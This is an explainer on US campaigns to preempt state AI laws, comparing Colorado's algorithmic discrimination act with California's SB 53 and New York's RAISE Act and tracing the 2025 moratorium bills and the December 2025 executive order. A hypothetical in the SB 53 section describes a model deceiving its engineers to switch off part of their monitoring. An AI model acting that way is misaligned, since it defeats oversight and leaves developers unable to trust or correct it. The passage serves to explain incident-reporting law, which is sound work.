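# Frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws as targets of US campaigns to preempt state AI law

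## The two kinds of state AI law and how federal law can override them

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Since 2025, the White House, members of Congress and parts of the AI industry have tried to use it against state AI laws. Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so the states have written most of the US rules specific to AI.

The dispute centers on two kinds of state law. Algorithmic discrimination laws aim to prevent automated systems from treating protected groups worse in decisions such as hiring, lending or housing. Colorado enacted the best-known example in 2024. Frontier safety laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most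 state AI laws and proposals instead deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

Frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws bind different companies for different reasons, and a federal measure could override one kind and leave the other in force. Advocates of preemption often speak of a single patchwork of state rules.

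### Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) centers on "high-risk" systems, which it defines as any AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on what the resident pays for them. Whether a system is high-risk does not depend on its size. A small program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a very large chatbot is not if it only answers questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, because any AI-generated score or recommendation that serves as a basis for the decision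 is a substantial factor.

The act defines algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" means the definition also covers disparate impact, in which a rule that appears neutral leads to worse outcomes for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition excludes a company's testing of its own system for bias and the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

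Both the developer (the company that builds the system) and the deployer (the business or agency that uses it on people) must use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This standard is open-ended, but the act presumes that a company has used reasonable care if it has carried out the act's specific duties, unless the state proves otherwise.

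For example, an online lender that is not a bank and has 200 employees might buy a credit-scoring model from a software vendor and turn down applicants who score below a cutoff. Refusing a loan is a consequential decision and the score is a substantial factor in it, so the model is high-risk. The vendor must give the lender a summary of the training data, the model's known limitations, an account of how the vendor tested for discrimination, and instructions for use and monitoring. The lender must run a risk management program. It must also complete an impact assessment when it deploys the model, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment covers the model's purpose, data and performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps the lender has taken against that risk.

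Before the decision, the lender tells the applicant that an AI system will help make it. After a refusal, the lender gives the principal reasons, how the score contributed, and the type and source of the data behind the score. The applicant can correct errors, such as a wrong income figure, and can appeal, with human review where that is technically feasible. If the lender's annual review finds that the model rejects Hispanic applicants more often than others who repay equally well, and that difference is unlawful, the lender has 90 days to notify the attorney general.

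The act has many exemptions. A bank counts as compliant if its regulators already examine it under equivalent rules on high-risk AI, which is why the lender in the example is not a bank. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees can, under certain conditions, skip the risk program and the impact assessment, but it still has a duty of care and must give applicants the required notices.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a violation is a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection statute. A company has a defense if it finds and cures the problem itself and otherwise follows a recognized risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Consumers cannot sue under the act, but they keep any claims they have under laws of general applicability (laws that do not single out AI), such as civil rights statutes.

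None of these duties came into force. The signed text set a start date of February 1, 2026, and legislators later moved it to June 30. Governor Jared Polis signed a bill on May 14, 2026, that repealed and replaced the act (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

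### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's legislature first passed a tougher frontier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, later bills in several states put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Newsom signed the first of them, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on September 29, 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed in December. Amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then rewrote it to follow California's law, so the two statutes now share most of their wording.

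A developer's duties depend on two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The European Union's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of that, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. New York originally used a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments replaced it with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends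 the RAISE Act* explains.

Frontier safety laws address much larger harms than a refused loan. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias in hiring or lending.

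A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in both statutes. It describes how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses its models against them;
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- uses outside evaluators;
- protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model, from theft;
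- responds to incidents and manages the risks of its own internal use.

Under both statutes, the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and failing to follow its own framework is a violation. The findings in the California act justify this approach on the grounds that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

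The developer also publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model. A large developer's report includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of third-party involvement in them. Large developers also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

The statutes differ most on incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Both states require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

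California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendments. These sums are small for the companies concerned, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. The penalty clauses name only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

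California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each contain provisions the other lacks. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger. The RAISE Act forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file that lists their owners and contacts. It also charges developers for the cost of running the scheme. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, while adding them to SB 53 would require a new vote of California's legislature.

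Suppose a laboratory with $2 billion in revenue is about to release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its framework is already on its website. It publishes the transparency report by release day, and the "system card" that AI companies commonly issue with a new model satisfies this requirement. No official has to approve the release, and only the laboratory's own framework could forbid it because of alarming test results. Three weeks later, its engineers find that the model deceived them during ordinary internal work to switch off part of their monitoring. Although nobody has been hurt, this is a critical safety incident if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the laboratory then has 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California. The same behavior in a test designed to provoke it would not be a reportable incident.

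SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois's law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which reported that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic could register in New York from November 10. A week later, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, and according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that frontier models should be regulated through published safety frameworks.

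### The two kinds compared

| | Colorado SB 24-205, as enacted | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems, in many industries | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties on a handful of large firms |
| What triggers them | Use of AI in a consequential decision about a person | Training computation above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
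| What they have to do | Take reasonable care, assess impacts, notify consumers, offer correction and appeal | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents |
| Harm in view | Unlawful discrimination against individuals and groups | Mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Status, December 2026 | Repealed before it took effect | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act starts January 1, 2027 |

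The groups of companies can overlap. A frontier laboratory that sold a hiring tool to Colorado employers would have been a developer under SB 24-205, but the employers would come under SB 53 only if they trained a frontier model themselves. Colorado's law therefore gave far more businesses a reason to oppose it than SB 53 did, including many that don't build AI.

Several other laws resemble Colorado's. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses an automated tool to screen candidates. Illinois HB 3773, in force since January 2026, amends the state's civil rights statute to bar employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell workers when they use it. California's new automated-decision rules were issued under its privacy law and take effect on the same day as Colorado's replacement act. Zweifel-Keegan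 (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may fall outside the California rules because the privacy law covers only certain businesses.

Some state AI laws fit neither kind. Chatbot laws aim to protect people who talk to AI systems. Colorado passed one in 2026, HB 26-1263, and its attorney general is writing rules for it alongside those for SB 26-189, as the US Chamber of Commerce notes in its comments (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Deepfake laws restrict fabricated images, audio and video, chiefly sexual material and election deception. California's training-data law makes developers of generative AI post documentation about the data they used. Like SB 53, it requires developers to disclose information, but it has no computing threshold and is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

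### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and courts recognize three kinds of preemption. In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), the Supreme Court held that preemption requires a constitutional provision or a federal statute. Congress has enacted little on AI that could preempt state law, which is an obstacle for anyone who wants to override state AI laws quickly.

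*Express preemption* occurs when Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. The federal pensions act of 1974, for example, supersedes state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. How far such a clause reaches depends on its wording. A clause covering state rules on the development of AI models would displace SB 53 and most of the RAISE Act, but would largely leave in place a lender's duty to explain a refusal. A clause covering automated decisions would displace that duty and largely spare the two safety laws. Congress also chooses whether to set a federal floor, which states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which they may not. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to legislate, and that a true preemption clause has to regulate private actors.

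*Conflict preemption* applies even without such a clause, where a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal safety standard had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passenger restraint. The Court held that a state-law claim faulting Honda for leaving out an airbag conflicted with that standard. A federal AI rule that deliberately left developers a choice could likewise preempt a state law that took it away.

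The frontier statutes limit the room for such conflicts. Both let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. SB 53 also provides that it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or to the extent that federal law preempts it. It in turn preempts Californian cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

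*Field preemption* applies where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Court treated nuclear safety as a federal field but upheld California's moratorium on new reactors because the state had an economic reason for it. Frontier AI has no comparable federal regulation, and no federal agency licenses models. Field preemption is even less likely for discrimination. Congress has legislated on it for decades, but the main federal statutes on employment and credit discrimination expressly preserve most state law on the subject.

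Opponents can also challenge a state law in court under the dormant Commerce Clause, without relying on a federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts infer that this power limits how states may affect that trade even when Congress has not acted. Courts almost always strike down laws that discriminate against out-of-state business, but they usually uphold a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike unless its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit. This balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

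Critics of state AI laws tend to stress their effects in other states, and here the frontier laws look more vulnerable than Colorado's. A lender can give a notice only to Colorado applicants, but a laboratory trains a model once for the whole country, so a safety framework written to comply with California law is in practice a national one. But the Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the affected farms were in other states, and it refused to treat out-of-state effects alone as almost always invalidating a law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers wherever they are based, so a claim that they discriminate against out-of-state companies would also be difficult. Challengers would be left with the *Pike* test, under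 which a court would have to weigh the burden of publishing some documents and filing reports against the benefit of preventing mass casualties.

An executive order is weaker than any of these. It is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and its authority must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Court held this in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. President George W. Bush later issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to an international judgment. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court ruled for Texas because Congress had not made the judgment binding on the states.

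The order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025 therefore could not annul any of them. According to DWT, it directs federal agencies to challenge laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Justice Department can sue, but it needs one of the legal grounds above and a judge who accepts it. An agency can issue a regulation that preempts state law, but only within the powers Congress has given it. The administration can attach conditions to federal grants where the grant statute allows. Those conditions put pressure on a state to change its law, but the law remains valid in the meantime. A state AI statute stays enforceable until a court blocks it, Congress displaces it or the state legislature repeals it.

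## The 2025 moratorium bills, which covered both kinds of law

Congress can override many state laws with a single clause, and Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to do this to state AI laws. In May, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. The moratorium covered both algorithmic discrimination laws and frontier safety laws, and its exceptions would not have exempted either. The Senate removed it from the bill on July 1. In November, House leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill.

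### The House text

The moratorium was part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* (2025), President Trump's main tax and spending bill. One section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, partly with commercial AI. The same section would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing, though not from passing, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce.

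The bill defined these terms broadly, with no minimum size, cost or level of risk. It defined an AI model as a software component that uses AI to turn inputs into outputs, and an AI system as nearly any tool that runs even partly on AI. It defined an automated decision system as a computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

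The term "automated decision systems" best fitted Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205. It covered scores that materially influence a human decision, such as a credit score that leads a lender to refuse a loan, which is close to Colorado's test of a "substantial factor". It also covered scores from ordinary statistical modeling, and so included some software that few people would call AI. Because the ban applied to local governments, it would also have covered New York City's bias audits for hiring tools.

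The moratorium bills covered frontier safety laws through the term "AI models." Those laws regulate companies, but a duty to assess a model or report on its risks also regulates the model. The RAISE Act was more exposed in mid-2025 than it would be now. At that time, the bill would have barred developers from deploying a large model that created an unreasonable risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*).

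The exceptions covered four groups of laws:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up procedures such as permitting and procurement;
- laws that place no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes it or a law of general applicability imposes it equally on comparable systems without AI;
- laws that charge only reasonable, cost-based fees and treat AI like comparable systems;
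- provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

The word "and" linked the first three exceptions, so on a literal reading a law had to satisfy all three, and hardly any law would. A civil rights statute, for example, does not exist to help companies deploy AI. Commentators generally read the exceptions separately, but even that reading would not have exempted Colorado's act or a frontier safety law. The bill listed "documentation" among the substantive requirements, and impact assessments and safety frameworks are documents that only AI companies or users of AI must produce.

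The criminal exception was added late and does not appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' print of May 20, two days before the vote. It would have preserved criminal bans on sexual deepfakes, but not Colorado's act or the frontier safety laws, which rely on civil enforcement.

Haykel (June 2025) assessed 16 enacted state laws in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Haykel judged that the moratorium would likely void six, including Colorado's act and Illinois HB 3773, and might void eight more. None of the 16 was a frontier safety law, but Haykel also concluded that the moratorium would curb laws like the RAISE Act and California's vetoed SB 1047.

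With both kinds of law blocked, a rejected loan applicant could still have sued under a state civil rights statute that applies equally to biased algorithms and biased loan officers, provided the courts read the exceptions separately. But the applicant would have lost the notice, explanation and appeal that Colorado's law requires, which make such a claim easier to bring. On frontier safety, no law of general applicability requires a laboratory to publish a plan for catastrophic risk, so the public would have had to rely on voluntary disclosure.

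The ban might also have faced a constitutional challenge because it told states what they could not enforce without setting a federal rule for companies, which *Murphy v. NCAA* arguably forbids. But defenders had a good reply. In the same case, the Supreme Court accepted a similarly worded airline statute because, in effect, it gave airlines a right to be free of state rules.

### The broadband condition and the compromise

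The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the bill 29 to 24 on May 14, according to the National Law Review's *US House of Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

Republicans used a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, a senator can object to a provision that has no real budgetary purpose, and waiving a successful objection takes 60 votes, as the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains. A bare ban on state laws was vulnerable to such an objection, which gave Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Commerce Committee, a reason to make the ban a condition of receiving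 federal money.

His committee's version of June 5 offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through BEAD, the federal program that pays states to extend broadband. To be eligible, a state had to pause its AI regulations, Fulton reported for CQ-Roll Call. States that declined the money could have kept their laws. The pause applied to every covered AI law, so California could not have qualified by suspending its rules on automated decisions while keeping a frontier safety law.

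The amount of money at stake remained in dispute until the end. Cruz said that the condition did not apply to the existing program. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that it could still apply to all $42.45 billion (Neenan, 2025, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*). She argued that the commerce secretary could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state accepted the new money and its condition.

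In the last days of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. It cut the period to five years and exempted certain laws of general applicability. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* quotes the exemption, which gave as examples laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Even these laws were exempt only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

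Colorado's act and the frontier safety laws single out AI, so the compromise would not have protected them. The burden test also threatened laws that the exception named. Cantwell argued that a law against addictive social media feeds necessarily burdens the algorithms behind them, and a company could have made the same argument against a disparate impact claim over a hiring tool.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day. At about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment from Blackburn, Cantwell and Susan Collins to strike the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*).

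The vote count overstates the opposition to preemption, because even Cruz supported the amendment after the deal collapsed. The real margin was narrow. Republicans held 53 seats, and IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* counts four Republican senators who opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate. With every Democrat also opposed, those four were enough to defeat it.

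### Which laws the defenders named

Defenders of the moratorium named states more often than particular statutes. At a hearing on May 8, 2025, Cruz warned against the "command and control policies of Europe" and praised a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. During the budget debate, the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, said that "states like California & Colorado shouldn't regulate AI to death", a statement that Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. In *Blackburn-Cruz 'AI Moratorium' compromise is a win for tech consumers*, Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, which backed the compromise, instead attacked "California and New York's over-the-top AI regulations".

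Cruz returned to the subject at a September hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership* quotes Cruz asking why laws "such as those in California and Colorado" threatened AI innovation. Kratsios replied, "We do not believe in allowing this patchwork to go forward," according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

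At that point neither California nor New York had a frontier safety law in force:

| Date in 2025 | Colorado SB 24-205 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22: House passes the moratorium | Enacted in 2024 | An early version of the bill | Before the legislature |
| July 1: Senate removes it | Enacted | Main transparency duties not yet in the bill | Through the legislature, awaiting the governor |
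| September: Cruz questions Kratsios | Enacted | Not signed until September 29 | Awaiting the governor |
| November: defense-bill attempt | Enacted | Enacted | Awaiting the governor |

Lists of enacted statutes that the moratorium would hit left out frontier safety laws only because none had been enacted yet. Cantwell's June memo, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), includes Colorado's act, deepfake laws, and the privacy laws of 17 states that let people opt out of automated profiling, but no frontier safety law.

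Timing is a weaker explanation for the defenders' choices, because they could attack bills as well as statutes. SB 1047 had caused a national controversy the year before, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act during the Senate debate. Ossowski's mention of New York may have referred to the act, but the statement did not identify a law.

Colorado was a clear target in 2025, but references to California could have meant several kinds of law, not necessarily frontier safety laws. California already had laws on AI training data and on labeling AI-generated content. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, a commentary in favor of preemption, gives the example of a California bill that would require human oversight of automated decisions and yearly assessments for bias. That bill is much closer to Colorado's act than to SB 53.

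### Who opposed a blanket ban

Defenders made a serious argument that different rules in each state would burden small companies most, because they cannot afford large compliance departments. Haykel, though critical of the moratorium, accepted that a single national standard could help start-ups and make the law clearer. Critics objected that Congress would suspend the state rules without replacing them.

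Children's safety drew the broadest group of opponents. A coalition of more than 130 organizations rejected the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Cantwell warned that the compromise could weaken lawsuits over addictive social media and block proposed chatbot laws, such as a New York bill requiring chatbots to give users a suicide hotline number. Blackburn had long worked on children's privacy and wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act before it restricted the states.

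Artists in Tennessee, Blackburn's home state, had a particular stake in the moratorium because the state's ELVIS Act protects people against unauthorized imitations of their voices, including those made with AI. Haykel thought the moratorium might void the act, depending on whether a court looked only at the 2024 amendment or at the whole publicity-rights statute it amended. When Blackburn left the deal, she said the provision could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

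Civil rights concerns came mainly from Democrats and consumer groups. Cantwell's memo cited discrimination as one of the harms that the threatened laws address, but did not mention catastrophic risk. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, later objected to preemption partly because AI can worsen racial disparities at work. Haykel's paper names two frontier safety bills without discussing the dangers they address. The compromise named children's safety and the protection of a person's likeness, but not discrimination or catastrophic risk.

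State officials also defended their own power to legislate, whatever the subject. The Transparency Coalition counted 260 Republican state lawmakers, 259 Democrats and one independent among the signers of a letter against the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment noted that Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, opposed it too. Many of these opponents would have had less reason to object to a bill that displaced only Colorado's act or only frontier safety laws.

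### The defense bill

The Carnegie Endowment suggested in July that the defeat might deter another attempt for some time. Less than five months later, on November 17, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering putting preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act, and Trump backed the idea on social media the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Congress passes this act every year, so sponsors of unrelated measures often try to attach them to it.

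FedScoop's *Trump appears to ready executive order on state AI law preemption* (2025) described the plan as another moratorium on state AI laws. In his post, Trump asked for a federal standard and complained in particular that states were trying to "embed DEI into AI models", as Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025) reports. This complaint about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) concerned rules like Colorado's and had little to do with catastrophic risk. But the November 2025 draft of an executive order also criticized SB 53, which was now law, alongside Colorado's act. SB 53's inclusion so soon after enactment supports the view that timing had kept frontier safety laws off earlier lists.

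Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill could be filibustered, so its supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democrats. By November 24, according to Crowell & Moring, Democratic opposition had stalled the attempt at preemption, and the White House was reportedly holding back its order while Congress debated. Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025, and the defense bill that Congress passed that month did not preempt state AI laws.

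## How the December 2025 order came to name Colorado and not California

The November 2025 draft of President Trump's order on state AI laws criticized both California's SB 53 and Colorado's SB 24-205. The order he signed on December 11 mentioned only Colorado's law. The reference to SB 53 was cut from the opening statement of purpose, which gives no agency any instructions. The order's instructions to agencies barely changed, and some of them fit SB 53 and the RAISE Act better than they fit Colorado's law. The deletion is therefore weak evidence of a retreat from challenging frontier safety laws.

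### The November draft

*White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the administration circulated the six-page draft on November 19, while House Republicans were considering adding preemption to the defense bill. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, then released the full text. The order could still change, according to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025).

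The draft's first section made a different complaint about each state's law. It described California's SB 53 as a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" that rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. Colorado's law, according to the draft, might force AI models to "embed DEI in their programming" and to give inaccurate answers so that no protected group fared worse than others.

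The draft then blamed both laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The charge made little sense for Colorado's law, because many technology companies opposed it and its supporters were worried about unfair loan and job decisions.

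The draft's wording made more sense as an attack on SB 53 and on Anthropic, the AI developer that had endorsed the bill in September. Five weeks before the draft, David Sacks, the White House special advisor for AI and crypto, had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". The draft did not name Anthropic, so the connection is an inference, but its wording is very close to Sacks's.

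### What the White House changed

The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the draft's nine sections in the same order.

| Section | November draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Criticizes SB 53 and Colorado's law; blames regulatory capture; cites over 1,000 state bills | Criticizes only Colorado's law; adds the burden on start-ups and state rules that reach beyond state borders |
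| 2. Policy | A "minimally burdensome, uniform" national framework | The same, without "uniform" |
| 3. AI Litigation Task Force | Challenges state AI laws in court | Challenges state AI laws that are inconsistent with section 2 |
| 4. Commerce Department list | State laws that conflict with section 1 | "Onerous" state laws that conflict with section 2; may also list laws that promote innovation |
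| 5. Federal funding | Denies some broadband money to states with listed laws; agencies consider conditions on other grants | The same, with small changes of wording |
| 6. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Considers a federal disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | Unchanged |
| 7. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explains when the ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws on "truthful outputs" | Unchanged |
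| 8. Legislation | White House officials draft a preemption bill | The same, but the bill must leave certain kinds of state law alone |
| 9. General provisions | Standard legal language | Essentially unchanged |

Section 4 of the draft told the Commerce Department to list laws that conflicted with the policy in section 1, which also condemned SB 53, so Commerce could hardly have left SB 53 off the list. In the signed order, section 4 instead refers Commerce to section 2, a single sentence that mentions no state. Commerce could therefore omit SB 53 without contradicting the president, but it could also include the law, since almost any duty on AI companies is arguably more than "minimally burdensome".

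The statement of purpose has no direct effect on any law. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* described the draft's first two sections as statements of policy goals without legal force, and the same is true of the signed version. Naming Colorado's law but not California's SB 53 therefore did not change how easily either could be challenged in court.

One addition to section 1, the claim that state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders", fits frontier safety laws better than Colorado's law, because a frontier safety law in practice affects a developer's work in every state. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar constitutional argument in September 2025 against laws including New York's RAISE Act. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, judged that the argument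 had no merit against the laws named in the draft order, and expected the best-known frontier safety laws to survive it too.

The added concern for start-ups is more of a reason to name Colorado's law than SB 53, because Colorado's law would have covered many small companies, while SB 53's main duties fall only on large ones.

### Three clauses that can still reach frontier safety laws

Section 4 requires the Commerce Department to list, at a minimum, state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and state laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Frontier safety laws consist largely of duties to disclose and report, so the second category is an obvious way to target them.

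The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts allow many compelled disclosures, such as warnings and ingredient lists, especially when they require a business to state plain facts about its product. Courts are stricter when a state makes a company express views on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

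A challenger could compare SB 53 to that law, because a developer has to explain publicly how it judges catastrophic risk, and people disagree about how serious the risk is. California could reply that the developer is describing tests and safeguards for its own product, and that SB 53 lets it choose them. A summary of test results looks more like a product disclosure than an opinion on public affairs. The challenge is credible, but its outcome is uncertain.

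The disclosure clause also covers Colorado's law, because that law required notices and reports. The Justice Department included a compelled-speech claim when it joined a lawsuit against the law in April 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

Section 6 is more specific to frontier safety laws. Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the FCC must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that preempts conflicting state laws. Bullock presumed that this referred to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A standard for reporting on models would have little effect on most of Colorado's notices, because they concern decisions about a person, such as a refused loan.

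An FCC standard would displace more or less state law depending on whether the FCC meant it as a floor or a ceiling. Suppose it required each developer to file one safety summary a year. New York could still demand an incident report within 72 hours if the standard were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, a developer could argue that it preempted the extra report. The order does not settle this point or identify the companies that the standard would cover, as DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) notes.

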